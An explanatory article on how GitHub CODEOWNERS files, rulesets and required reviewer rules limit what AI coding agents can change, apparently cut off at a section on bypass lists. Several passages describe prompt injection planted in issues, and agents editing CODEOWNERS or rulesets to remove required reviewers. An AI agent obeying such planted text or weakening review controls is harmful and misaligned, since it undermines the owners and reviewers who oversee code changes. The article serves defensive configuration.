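# Code owner files and path rules as limits on what coding agents can change

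## Background: pull requests, protected branches and agents that write code

Code owner files and path rules let a software team set stricter rules for some files than for others. A team might let any developer change the help pages but require a payments engineer to approve every edit to the code that charges customers. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and rivals such as GitLab offer several controls of this sort. Teams first used them on work by colleagues and now also use them on coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction from a person.

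### What the rules attach to

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. An online shop, for example, might keep everything in one repository, with web pages under `web/`, the code that charges cards under `payments/`, scripts that alter the database under `db/migrations/`, and the instructions for automatic testing and release under `.github/workflows/`. Each of these is a path, the address of a file or directory inside the repository. A path pattern is an expression that matches a set of paths. In a code owner file, `/payments/` covers everything in the top-level directory of that name, and `*.sql` covers every file ending in `.sql`, though the matching rules can produce unexpected results.

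GitHub's glossary defines a branch as "a parallel version of a repository". A developer who wants to add discount codes to the shop can create a branch named `discount-codes` and work there without changing the main version. The main version is also a branch, called the default branch, which GitHub names `main` in new repositories. Developers save their work in commits, and a push sends those commits from the machine where they made them to the repository on the server.

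A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, which people can review before the merge. The branch that would change is the base branch. For example, if a developer proposes to merge `discount-codes` into `main`, then `main` is the base branch. Anyone who can read the repository can review the proposal, and GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can submit: comment, approve, or request changes. An approval is a review that submits the "approve" decision, as when a payments engineer marks the discount change as ready to merge.

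By default, a branch accepts any change from anyone with write access to the repository. A protected branch is one on which an administrator has set conditions, for instance that changes to `main` must arrive by pull request with two approvals. A ruleset, another way to set such conditions, is a named list of rules that applies to chosen branches or tags (labels for particular versions), or to every push. The shop could have one called "releases" that requires cryptographically signed commits on every branch whose name begins with `releases/`. Several rulesets can cover the same branch, and GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that the strictest version of each rule then applies. If one ruleset requires two reviews and another requires three, the branch needs three.

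Rulesets use patterns for both branch names and files, and people confuse the two because they look alike. In GitHub's examples, `releases/**/*` selects branches and `test/demo/**/*` selects files. A rule that protects a branch named `payments` does not protect a directory named `payments`.

### One task, from assignment to merge

Suppose someone at the shop writes an issue (a task or bug report stored with the repository) asking for a discount field at checkout. They assign it to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent creates a branch whose name starts with `copilot/` and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue. It then works in its own temporary environment, where it can read and change the code and run the tests. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the agent's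 limits as one repository, one branch at a time, exactly one pull request per task, and 59 minutes per session.

To add a discount field, the agent would plausibly edit the checkout form in `web/`, change the price calculation in `payments/` and add a script to `db/migrations/`. **The edit** is the earliest point at which a path rule can apply. If the agent's file-writing tool blocks writes under `payments/`, the price calculation stays unchanged. Whoever configures the agent sets this rule, because the repository's server has not yet received any of the work.

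Next, the agent commits its changes and pushes them to its branch. The server can check which files the commits change and reject the whole push if any of them has a forbidden path. GitHub calls this setting a push ruleset. The check doesn't depend on human review, and it works whether or not a pull request already exists.

When the agent has finished, it requests a review from the person who gave it the task, according to GitHub. Code owners, the people responsible for particular files, may hear of the change later. If the pull request is a draft, GitHub doesn't automatically request their review until someone marks it ready, according to *About code owners*. Reviewers read the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after the change. They can ask for corrections by mentioning the agent in a comment, and it pushes again.

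The last step is **the merge**. GitHub checks the pull request against the base branch's conditions, which can depend on the paths changed. GitHub tells companies preparing to use Copilot that it cannot merge pull requests or push to the default branch. A person therefore merges the change, or sets it to merge automatically once it meets every condition.

Copilot's restrictions do not apply to every agent. Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. Their pull requests appear under that developer's name on GitHub. A rule that identified agents by account would miss them, but a path rule still applies because it depends on which files changed.

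A team's choice among the three moments affects what can happen before the limit applies. If it applies at the merge, the agent can still draft a payments change for an expert to judge, which is often what the team wants. But the draft sits on a branch until then, and automated workflows may run on it before anyone has approved the code. By default, GitHub holds back workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access allows them to run, but administrators can turn that protection off.

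Merge conditions also apply only to the branches they cover. GitHub lets the person who starts a Copilot task from chat choose the base branch. If they choose an unprotected `experiment` branch, the conditions on `main` don't apply to Copilot's changes until somebody tries to merge `experiment` into `main`. A push ruleset applies to every push to the repository, whichever branch it targets.

### Asking, requiring and refusing

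"The payments team looks after `payments/`" could describe any of three settings, and they protect the directory to very different degrees.

The weakest limit is a request for review. GitHub notifies the payments team that a pull request touches its files, but the merge doesn't have to wait for the team's response. If `main` has no other conditions, anyone with write access can merge the change a minute later, possibly before the team sees the notification.

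When a branch requires approval, a pull request cannot be merged until it is approved. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that requires a certain number of approvals from people with write permission, and a further option that requires approval from a code owner of the changed code. With only the first setting enabled, a colleague who works on the web pages can approve a change to the price calculation. By default, branch protection rules do not apply to the repository's administrators, even when code owner approval is required.

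The value of a required approval also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the diff, because GitHub can check that the right person clicked "Approve" but not whether they understood the change. An agent can push new commits after the approval, so the approval may cover code the reviewer never saw. GitHub can dismiss approvals when the diff changes, but a team has to turn that on.

A refusal works differently, because a reviewer's approval can't override it. If a push ruleset blocks `.github/workflows/`, it rejects a correct and urgent fix to a workflow as well as a harmful change. Getting the fix through requires an exemption in the ruleset or a change to the rule. A block suits files that nobody should change through the ordinary process, but it would be a nuisance for a directory that changes every week, and people would soon ask for exemptions.

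A "request changes" review is one person's objection to one pull request, and is much weaker than a refusal. It blocks the merge on a protected branch with required reviews, but if the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss it.

When GitHub introduced code owners in July 2017, it separated requesting an owner's review from requiring one. The launch post, *Introducing code owners*, presented the feature as a solution when it was "not always clear who should review files". A team could now list file patterns and their owners in a file named `CODEOWNERS`, and GitHub would automatically request reviews from the matching owners. For "projects with more rigorous review processes", a separate option on protected branches blocked the merge until an owner of each owned file had left a review. The idea came from the `OWNERS` files used in Chromium, the open-source project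 behind Google's Chrome browser.

These features were designed for human authors, and a `CODEOWNERS` file alone still only notifies owners of changes, without requiring their approval. In its current advice on agents, GitHub tells companies to name owners for the files that configure Copilot and to switch on the rule that requires those owners' approval.

### Why agents raise the stakes

One agent run can cross several layers of a codebase, as the discount example does, but the figures show only modest differences between agent pull requests and others in the number of files changed. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that about 87% of the pull requests that agents started on GitHub changed more than one file, against 79% of those with no detected agent. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and colleagues, 2026) compares 18,375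 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones in 391 Java repositories. The agent-supported changes were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines of Java against 52, but the median number of Java files was three in both groups.

This evidence suggests that agents do not spread their edits much more widely than people do. The bigger difference is probably in who else gets involved. A web developer who has never written a database script will often ask someone before adding one. An agent can write the script in the same session as the form, and the database team may first learn of it after the merge unless an instruction or a path rule brings them into the discussion earlier.

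The text an agent reads can also steer it. An agent receives its task as text and reads more text as it works, in issues, comments and code. Someone can plant an instruction there, an attack known as prompt injection. Teams can set Copilot to start automatically whenever someone opens an issue, and on a public repository that person may be a stranger. Someone reporting a wrong date format could add a line telling the agent to make the release script download an extra file, and the agent might treat this as part of the job.

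A path limit applies to a change whatever led the agent to make it. If changes to the release script need the release team's approval, a change prompted by the planted line needs it too, even though the limit cannot detect that line. Path limits do not prevent harm from changes to unprotected paths, or harm that involves no file change, such as an agent sending a password to an outside server.

*Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its platform, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. That was more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. Rojas describes the figure as a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

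The number of agent pull requests has grown roughly sixfold since March, and expert attention has not kept pace. Even before the surge, many of them got little outside scrutiny. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* covers 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Only 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a similar finding by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology. They sorted 25,264 agent pull requests by who reviewed them and who committed to them, and found that one developer usually handled the review alone.

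These numbers probably understate how much people read. When Codex or Claude Code opens a pull request through a developer's account, that developer may study every line before merging and leave no trace that counts as outside review. Merge speed is also an ambiguous measure of how much people read. In the Java repositories, agent-supported pull requests merged after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 for human ones, but the typical repository there had three stars and three people opening pull requests, and a developer working almost alone doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

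Still, a developer who reads their own agent's work is only one reader, and often doesn't know the payments code. With 36 minutes between opening and merging, a payments engineer who only received a notification could easily miss the change. A required approval would make the merge wait for that engineer, but only for pull requests that touch `payments/`. Anyone available could still review changes to the help pages.

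## How a CODEOWNERS file turns a changed path into a required approval

GitHub uses the `CODEOWNERS` file to determine from the changed files whose approval a merge needs. Each line has a path pattern followed by one or more owners. An owner can be a person, written `@username`, or a team, written `@org/payments` for the payments team in an organisation named `org`. Anything after a `#` is a comment.

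### From changed files to owners

The procedure in GitHub's documentation comes down to five steps:

1. GitHub looks for a file named `CODEOWNERS` in `.github/`, then in the top-level directory (the root), then in `docs/`. It uses the first one it finds and ignores any others.
2. It reads the version of that file on the base branch, not the version on the branch that somebody wants to merge.
3. For each changed file, it finds the patterns that match the path and keeps only the last one.
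4. It collects the owners from the lines it kept and requests their reviews.
5. If the base branch requires code owner approval, GitHub blocks the merge until at least one owner of each owned file has approved.

The fifth step happens only if an administrator has turned on the "Require review from Code Owners" setting. Otherwise, GitHub stops after requesting the reviews.

When several patterns match a file, only the last one counts, even if an earlier one is more specific. A bare `*`, which matches every file, therefore overrides a full file name further up if it is on the last line. GitLab uses the same rule. In an example from GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, the line `*.md @doc-team` comes first and `terms.md @legal-team` second, so the legal team owns `terms.md`. If the two lines were swapped, the documentation team would own it. People therefore usually put general patterns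 at the top and exceptions below them.

### A worked example with four changed files

Take a repository with these five lines in `.github/CODEOWNERS`:

```
*               @org/platform
/src/auth/      @org/identity
/src/payments/  @org/payments
*.sql           @org/data
/.github/       @org/security
```

The platform team owns any file without a more specific owner. The identity team owns the login code, and the data team owns every database script, wherever it is. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to add a feature that logs customers out after a failed payment. The agent edits the session code, adds a database script under the payments directory, updates the readme and changes the automated tests. The table shows who owns each file with the CODEOWNERS lines in their current order, and after two small changes to that order.

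| Changed file | Matching patterns, top to bottom | Owner in the order above | Owner if `*.sql` moves above `/src/payments/` | Owner if `*` moves to the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/auth/session.ts` | `*`, `/src/auth/` | identity | identity | platform |
| `src/payments/migrations/012.sql` | `*`, `/src/payments/`, `*.sql` | data | payments | platform |
| `README.md` | `*` | platform | platform | platform |
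| `.github/workflows/test.yml` | `*`, `/.github/` | security | security | platform |

With the rules in their original order, the identity, data, platform and security teams must all approve. The payments team isn't included, even though the script is in that team's directory, because the later `*.sql` rule overrides the one for `/src/payments/`. The data team might well notice that the script would lock a large table for too long, but not know how the shop records a partial refund.

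Moving `*.sql` up one line makes the payments team the script's required approver instead of the data team. Four teams still have to approve, so the swap is easy to miss. Database scripts outside `/src/payments/` would still go to the data team, including those in `/src/auth/`, because `*.sql` still comes after the `/src/auth/` line.

In either order, GitHub requests a review from only one of the teams. Adding the line `/src/payments/**/*.sql @org/payments @org/data` at the bottom would make GitHub request a review from both, but an approval from either would be enough. To require both approvals, the repository needs a required reviewer rule, which is set in a ruleset rather than in the `CODEOWNERS` file.

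Moving `*` to the bottom does far more damage because it becomes the last match for every file. One approval from the platform team then covers the login code, the database script and the workflow. All five lines are still valid, and GitHub reports no error. A person or an agent asked to "add a default owner" could easily make this mistake by appending the line to the end of the file.

A team can check who owns a file without opening a pull request. On GitHub, hovering over the shield icon in the file's header opens a tooltip with the owner and the number of the `CODEOWNERS` line that assigns them. The tooltip uses the `CODEOWNERS` file on the branch the person is viewing.

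Most real files are shorter than this one. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, examined 645 valid `CODEOWNERS` files from the 10,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. The median file had two rules, and 40% had only one. In 244 files the only pattern was `*`, so the same owners were responsible for everything and rule order didn't matter. But the average was about 40 rules, so some files are very long, and in those a rule near the bottom can easily override an earlier one that its writer never saw.

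### Patterns that match more or less than expected

`CODEOWNERS` patterns mostly follow the rules of `.gitignore`, a file that lists what Git should leave out of a repository. Developers and coding agents have seen many `.gitignore` files, but some of the rules they learned from them don't apply to `CODEOWNERS`.

`CODEOWNERS` files don't support the exclamation mark that makes an exception in a `.gitignore` file. If someone writes `/src/payments/ @org/payments` and then `!/src/payments/README.md`, the payments team still owns the readme, which adds a little reviewing time. Ranges in square brackets don't work either, and using them can weaken protection. Someone might write `/src/payments/v[0-9]/ @org/payments` to make the payments team own the numbered directories, but the line has no effect, and those files keep the owner assigned by an earlier line, if any.

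Paths in a CODEOWNERS file are case sensitive, so a line for `/src/Payments/` does not cover `src/payments/`. Developers on a Mac can miss this because their file system may treat the two spellings as the same directory. GitHub applies the patterns on its servers, which treat the spellings as different.

Mistakes with slashes and asterisks are harder to notice. The pattern `docs/*` matches `docs/getting-started.md` but not `docs/build-app/troubleshooting.md`, which is one level further down. `/docs/` matches both. In the worked example, changing `/.github/` to `/.github/*` would leave `.github/CODEOWNERS` with the security team but give `.github/workflows/test.yml` to the platform team. With a slash at the front, `/apps/` matches only the `apps` directory at the top of the repository, whereas `apps/` matches any directory of that name, at any depth. The pattern `payments/` would therefore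 also give the payments team the help pages in `docs/payments/`.

Owners of the same pattern have to share a line, because a later line with the same pattern replaces the earlier one. Suppose the file contains `/src/auth/ @org/identity`, and somebody adds `/src/auth/ @org/security` below it so that the security team also reviews login changes. The identity team then stops receiving review requests for its own code.

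A pattern can be listed without an owner. If `/src/payments/ @org/payments` comes first and `/src/payments/generated/` follows with no owner, files in the `generated` directory have no code owner, and anyone with write access can approve changes to them. A team might do this for files that a program rewrites on every build, where an expert's approval would mostly add delay.

Accidentally deleting only the owner from a line can leave files less protected than deleting the whole line, even though it is a smaller change in the diff. If someone deletes the whole `/src/payments/` line from the example, most payments files fall back to the platform team through `*`. If they delete only `@org/payments` and leave the pattern, those files have no owner, because the ownerless line is still the last match.

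### What counts as an owner's approval

*Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners*, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, recommends turning on "Require review from Code Owners" but rates leaving it off as low severity. That rating seems fair for a small project whose reviewers all know the whole codebase, but too mild for the shop, where the web developers don't know the payments code.

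The setting exists in both branch protection rules and rulesets. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists it among the options under "Require a pull request before merging". In both, every changed file that has an owner needs approval from any one of the owners on its line before merging. Adding a second name to a line therefore widens the group of people who can approve alone, rather than adding a second check. If a line lists a team of thirty, any one of the thirty can approve.

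The four teams' approvals can also come from fewer than four people. An engineer on both the identity and security teams owns both the session code and the workflow, so one approval from that engineer covers both. In a small company, where the same few people belong to most teams, the worked example might need only two reviewers.

Authors cannot approve their own pull requests on GitHub. When a payments engineer runs an agent such as Claude Code through their own account, they are the author, and another member of the payments team has to approve. Copilot has its own account, so the engineer who gave it the task is not formally the author. That engineer can approve the pull request, but under a separate GitHub rule, their approval doesn't count toward the number the branch requires. In either case, a path with only one owner becomes awkward once that owner starts using an agent on it, so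 two owners per path is a practical minimum.

Since September 2026, an AI system can also give the approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's reviewing feature submit approvals that count toward the number a branch requires. GitHub doesn't say they also count as a code owner's approval. The feature is off by default, and a repository's administrators can choose which paths Copilot may approve. If a branch requires one approval from anybody, an agent could write a change and Copilot could supply the only approval. If the branch also requires code owner approval, the payments team must still approve changes to its own files, while Copilot could approve changes to the help pages.

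An owner's approval survives an agent's later commits unless the team has set GitHub to dismiss outdated approvals. A milder setting requires an approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub presents it as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, because earlier approvals stay in place, but calls dismissal the safer choice for teams worried that someone could slip unapproved code into an approved pull request. Dismissal seems worth the effort of approving again for sensitive paths that agents edit, because the data team's approval of a database script means little if the agent has since rewritten it.

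### Agents that open drafts

GitHub does not request reviews from code owners while a pull request is a draft, so they may learn of an agent's work late. A draft cannot be merged, so the delay does not let unapproved changes into `main`. But by the time GitHub asks the payments team for a review, the agent may have finished, and the person who set the task may already be happy with a design that the payments team would have rejected at the outset.

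Waiting to request reviews makes sense because much of what an agent produces early in a task is half finished, and some drafts are abandoned. If every draft sent a request to four teams, people would learn to ignore the notifications. It is reasonable to leave the pull request as a draft and mention one owner by hand if the agent has changed something sensitive.

Teams can't always predict whether an agent will open a pull request as a draft or as ready for review. In *Cloud Agents API*, a July 2026 thread on the support forum for the coding agent Cursor, a user described agents that start automatically to repair failed nightly builds. From mid-May to 11 June, all 15 of their pull requests opened as drafts, but from 15 June to 10 July, 15 in a row opened ready for review. On 15 July the user's system sent two identical requests about two minutes apart, but only one produced a draft. Cursor's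 staff replied that drafts are the default but that the prompt can change this, which makes the behaviour "inherently non-deterministic". The user's prompt already told the agent to mark its work as ready, but on the draft runs that step had no effect on GitHub.

This is one user's experience with one product, but in any product where two runs of the same job can differ in this way, owners may hear about one change immediately and about the next only when somebody notices a forgotten draft.

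Cursor's Automations, which run agents on a schedule or in response to events, behave more consistently. They always open pull requests as drafts, as staff confirmed in *Allow Automations to create Ready-for-review PRs (not only Draft)*. The user who raised this had a workflow that automatically merged any pull request marked as ready, and wanted to avoid the daily step of marking the draft as ready. In that setup, marking a draft as ready requests reviews from the code owners and starts the merge at the same time. If the branch doesn't require their approval, the change can reach `main` before any of them sees the request.

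### Why a pull request cannot choose its own reviewers

`CODEOWNERS` is an ordinary file in the repository, so an agent can edit it. Suppose a planted instruction leads an agent to change the card-charging code and, in the same pull request, to replace `@org/payments` with the name of a friendly account. The payments team must still approve that pull request, because GitHub reads the file from the base branch, `main`, where the team is listed as the owner. The edit also adds `.github/CODEOWNERS` to the changed files, which in the worked example means the security team must approve too.

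The same rule applies to forks, which are separate copies of a repository under another account. When a stranger proposes a change from a fork, GitHub uses the `CODEOWNERS` file in the original repository, on the branch that would receive the change. Anything the stranger or their agent writes in the fork's copy doesn't affect whose approval the change needs.

In a stack of pull requests, each one builds on the one below it, so the direct base of the second is the branch of the first. GitHub treats every pull request in the stack as though it targeted the base of the whole stack, typically `main`, and reads the code owners from there. An edit to `CODEOWNERS` in the bottom pull request therefore doesn't change the code owners for the ones above it.

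Even outside a formal stack, a pull request can use another working branch as its base. When someone mentioned Copilot in a comment on a colleague's pull request, the agent used to open a second pull request based on the first one's branch (GitHub, 2025). Copilot now pushes its commits straight to the existing branch by default, but people can still ask for a separate pull request. GitHub would then take the owners from the CODEOWNERS file on the colleague's branch, including any edits made there. It reads the file on `main` only when someone proposes to merge the combined work into `main`.

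Each branch has its own copy of the CODEOWNERS file, so a correction on `main` does not reach a release branch created earlier. If an agent's task targets that release branch, GitHub uses the owners listed in the branch's older copy. Teams that maintain several versions of a product have to copy ownership changes to each release branch, as they do with security fixes.

By contrast, since July 2026, GitHub's Copilot code review has read its custom instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes (GitHub, 2026). GitHub did this so developers could test new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can also change the guidance for its own AI review, for example by editing `REVIEW.md` or `AGENTS.md`. A team that lets Copilot's approvals count should probably give those files an owner and keep them off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

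### The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too

Reading `CODEOWNERS` from the base branch stops a pull request from changing its own reviewers, but it can still change the reviewers for later ones. An agent could first propose removing a few words from the payments line, which may look like housekeeping. If the file has no owner, anyone with write access can approve this. Once the change is merged into `main`, a second pull request can change the card-charging code without approval from the payments team.

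An agent can weaken a CODEOWNERS file without malice. It may rename a directory, update the ownership lines to match, and get one wrong. Or a developer may ask it to find out why a pull request is stuck, and deleting an owner would unblock the pull request.

GitHub advises teams to name an owner for the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. It says the most secure method is to keep the file in `.github/` and make the repository's owner the code owner of either that file, with the line `/.github/CODEOWNERS @owner_username`, or the whole directory. The line has to come after any other pattern that matches the file, because the last matching pattern takes precedence.

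The choice of directory matters because of the search order. Suppose a team keeps `CODEOWNERS` in the root and protects it with the line `/CODEOWNERS @org/security`. An agent adds a new file at `.github/CODEOWNERS`. The protective line doesn't match that path, so the security team need not approve. Once the new file is on `main`, GitHub finds it first and ignores the old one, which remains in the root and still appears to be in force. A file already in `.github/` can't be displaced this way, because GitHub searches that directory first.

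Few projects write a line specifically to protect the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. Lulla and colleagues found `/.github/CODEOWNERS` in only 16 of the 645 files, `/.github/` in 48 and `.github/` in 17. Some other projects are still protected by `*`, which appears in 410 of the files and covers the `CODEOWNERS` file too unless a later line overrides it. How much this helps depends on who is listed as the owner of `*`. Two maintainers will probably notice an odd change to the ownership rules, but if the owner is a team that includes every developer in the company, any colleague's approval is enough.

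### Owners, authors and people with write access

GitHub identifies a file's owners without regard to who wrote it. Researchers often infer ownership from contributions instead. Lulla and colleagues, for instance, count a developer as a contribution-based owner of a file if they wrote at least 5% of its lines, and compare these developers with those named in `CODEOWNERS` files. Of 10,287 named individuals, 79% were not among the 100 most frequent committers in their repository, and only 1% were the most frequent committer.

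The authors take this as a sign that projects deliberately separate responsibility from authorship. The figures are weaker evidence for that than they first appear. A repository has only one top committer, and the repositories named about 16 individual owners on average, so the 1% figure could not have been higher than about 6%. The median repository named just one individual, so a minority of projects with very long lists supplied most of the people in the sample, and the 79% may mainly describe those projects. Still, being an owner is clearly different from having written the code, and many owners contribute few commits.

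Separating ownership from authorship is mostly an advantage for agent-written code. An agent may rewrite two thirds of `src/payments/` in a month, but neither the agent nor the developer who ran it becomes an owner. The payments team remains responsible until somebody edits the CODEOWNERS file. The drawback is that the team may end up owning a lot of code that none of its members wrote, and they will have to review the next change without remembering how that code was built.

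On GitHub, write permission covers the whole repository and lets people push to unprotected branches and give approvals that count toward required reviews. Code owners must have write permission, but having it doesn't make someone a code owner. A team named as an owner must also be visible and have write permission itself, even if every member already has it some other way. If the named person or team lacks access, GitHub assigns no owner. Other people can still edit owned files on their own branches.

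Some reasonable arrangements therefore require giving people more access than they need. A company may want its lawyers to approve changes to the `LICENSE` file and nothing else. To name them as code owners, it has to give them write permission for the entire repository, and their approvals then count on every file that has no owner of its own.

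## Requiring a named team for a path through rulesets

In the worked example, the last matching `CODEOWNERS` line did not require the payments team to approve changes to a database script in its own directory. GitHub's required reviewer rule fixes this by letting an administrator name a team in a ruleset, list file patterns, and set how many of the team's members must approve a pull request that changes a matching file. GitHub previewed the rule in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026.

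### Teams and numbers of approvals

The rule is an option under "Require a pull request before merging". It can name up to 15 teams, each with its own patterns and number of approvals, from 0 to 10. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* suggests requiring a review from the data platform team for every `*.sql` change and two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files. A `CODEOWNERS` line on GitHub can't require two reviews from one team, because a single approval from any owner on the line is enough.

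If the number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request, which can merge without the team's approval. The shop could use this to tell its customer support team about changes to the checkout page. An administrator could also test a pattern by leaving the number at zero for a month, counting how often GitHub adds the team, and then deciding whether the team could keep up with required reviews.

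Fifteen teams should be enough for a list of sensitive directories, but a large company would need more to record who looks after every part of its code. The rule accepts only teams, so you can't name an individual expert. Personal accounts have no teams, so the rule isn't available in their repositories. Like code owners, the teams need write permission.

The general number of required approvals is a separate setting that applies to every pull request, whatever files it changes. Honeydew, a data software company, lets customers keep several projects in separate folders of one repository. It tells customers who want to require approvals for only one folder to set this number to zero, because if they leave it at one, every change to the other folders needs a review too.

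GitHub doesn't say whether an approval from Copilot counts toward the approvals required from a named team. It presumably doesn't, because GitHub's documentation describes those as approvals from team members.

It is also unclear whether a payments engineer who gives Copilot a task in `src/payments/` can then approve the result on behalf of the payments team. GitHub doesn't count that approval toward the general number of required approvals, but doesn't mention the number required from a named team. Honeydew's customers have a similar problem, because its app opens pull requests under its own name, so the person who made a change could also approve it. The company advises them to keep people who publish changes out of the approving team and to require more than one approval for sensitive folders. Requiring two approvals from the payments team would work for Copilot too, since at least one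 would have to come from someone else.

### Patterns and exceptions

GitHub reads each team's patterns from top to bottom, as Git does with a `.gitignore` file. Unlike `CODEOWNERS`, the rule supports exceptions that start with an exclamation mark, which GitHub added after the preview. The payments team's list could be:

```
src/payments/**/*
!src/payments/README.md
```

The team then has to approve changes to everything in its directory except the readme. Swapping the two lines would put the broad pattern second, and it would match the readme again. An exception affects only the list that contains it, so changes to the readme could still need another team's approval.

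GitHub describes the pattern syntax in two ways. Its guide to the rule specifies the `.gitignore` format, in which `*.sql` matches scripts in any directory. *REST API endpoints for rules*, GitHub's reference for programs that manage rulesets, specifies fnmatch, which GitHub configures elsewhere so that an asterisk doesn't match a slash. If that setting applies here, `*.sql` would match only scripts at the top level of the repository. GitHub's own `*.sql` example suggests that the guide is right, but `**/*.sql` is safer because it should match the same scripts under either syntax.

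A small trial pull request is a good way to check a new pattern. Honeydew warns that if the pattern doesn't match the folder's name exactly, including capital letters, GitHub requests no reviewers and reports no error.

### The four changed files again

Suppose the repository in the worked example keeps its five `CODEOWNERS` lines in their original order and still requires code owner approval. An administrator adds two entries to the required reviewer rule. The first requires one approval from the payments team for changes to `src/payments/**/*`, and the second requires one approval from the data team for changes to `**/*.sql`. The agent's pull request changes the same four files.

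| Changed file | Code owner | Matching entries in the reviewer rule | Teams that must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/auth/session.ts` | identity | none | identity |
| `src/payments/migrations/012.sql` | data | payments, data | payments and data |
| `README.md` | platform | none | platform |
| `.github/workflows/test.yml` | security | none | security |

The database script now needs approval from both teams. GitHub checks each team's entry separately, so neither overrides the other, whatever their order. The pull request needs approval from five teams instead of four. One review from a data engineer should satisfy both the `CODEOWNERS` line and the data team's entry.

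As with code owners, an engineer who belongs to both teams could probably satisfy both entries with one review. If the shop wants two people to read every payments script, it should check who is on both teams, or require two approvals from one of the teams.

The reviewer rule also makes a misplaced catch-all pattern less dangerous. An entry that required the platform team's approval for every file would leave the payments and data requirements in place. The platform team would have far too much to review, and people would soon notice the mistake because their pull requests would be stuck.

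The two entries protect only the files they match. If the administrator turned off code owner approval and relied on the reviewer rule alone, the identity and security teams would need entries of their own. Otherwise, no particular team would have to approve changes to the session code or the workflow.

### GitLab's sections

GitLab can require approval from several teams for one file within `CODEOWNERS` itself. `CODEOWNERS` can have named sections, and the last matching pattern overrides earlier ones only within its own section. In GitLab's example, `model/db/CHANGELOG.txt` matches a general `*` line outside any section, a `*.txt` line in the documentation section and a `model/db/` line in the database section. A change to it needs three approvals, one from each group.

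On GitLab, the shop could get both approvals for its database script with two sections:

```
[Payments] @payments
/src/payments/

[Data] @data
*.sql
```

Writing `[Data][2]` instead of `[Data]` would require two approvals from the data team. The branch must have GitLab's code owner approval setting turned on, but the file sets both the list of teams and the number of approvals, so anyone who can get a change to that file merged can reduce the requirement for later changes. On GitHub, the extra requirement is in the repository's settings, where a pull request can't change it.

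### A file in the repository or a setting outside it

`CODEOWNERS` has a history like any other file, so a developer can look up who changed a line and in which pull request. Anyone with write access can propose a correction to the file, with or without an agent's help, but only administrators and people with a custom role that lets them edit rules can change a ruleset. Anyone who can read the repository can view its active rulesets, so a developer can find out why a merge is blocked without asking an administrator.

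Rulesets also avoid outdated copies on release branches, because one ruleset can target both `main` and every branch whose name begins with `releases/`. When an administrator corrects the ruleset, the correction applies to all of them at once.

On paid plans, a ruleset can cover many repositories in an organisation. A company with 200 repositories could use a single entry to require the security team's approval for changes to `.github/workflows/` in all of them. To do the same with `CODEOWNERS`, somebody would have to open 200 pull requests, and each repository's developers could later propose removing the line.

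The disadvantage of settings is that they can change without anyone reviewing a diff. GitHub (2026) made its Code Quality feature generally available in July 2026, and enabling it in a repository also created a ruleset that requested a Copilot review on every pull request to the default branch. After users objected, GitHub stopped creating the ruleset and turned off those settings in repositories that already had it. Nobody lost a required approval, but the review settings in those repositories changed twice without a pull request.

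GitHub lets programs create rulesets if their access token has write permission for repository administration. If an administrator runs a coding agent with such a token, the agent could change the rules as well as the code. Few coding tasks need this permission, so it makes sense to give the agent a token without it.

GitHub can import a ruleset from a JSON file, so a team could regain some of the benefits of a file by keeping the JSON in a repository and reviewing changes to it by pull request. An administrator would then import the approved version. If someone edited the ruleset directly in GitHub, the file would become inaccurate, so the team would have to compare the two from time to time.

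GitHub says the new rule "augments CODEOWNERS files but doesn't replace them", with `CODEOWNERS` defining ownership and the reviewer rule enforcing policy. It considers the file better for managing ownership, naming individuals as reviewers, and requesting optional reviews. The last reason is fairly weak, because a reviewer entry in the rule with zero required approvals also requests a team's review without blocking the merge. The other two are stronger, because the rule can't name individuals and is limited to 15 teams.

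It seems sensible to list the owners of the whole codebase in `CODEOWNERS` and keep the reviewer rule for the few paths where a missing approval would cause serious problems. The shop would then have `src/payments/` in both the file and the rule, and whoever renames the directory would have to update both.

### How rulesets combine

Rulesets have no order of priority. GitHub combines the rules from every ruleset that targets a branch, along with the branch protection rule if there is one, and applies the strictest version when the same rule is set in different ways. In GitHub's example, a ruleset requires signed commits and a branch protection rule on the same branch requires a linear history, meaning one without merge commits, so both requirements apply.

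An additional ruleset can therefore tighten the rules on a branch but not loosen them. Suppose the company requires the security team's approval for workflow files in every repository. The administrator of one repository can't cancel that requirement by creating a ruleset that requires no approvals. Adding `!.github/workflows/test.yml` to the repository's own reviewer rule wouldn't help either, because the company's entry would still match the file. The administrator would have to ask for a change to the company's ruleset or for a place on its bypass list.

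### Bypass lists and the Copilot exemption

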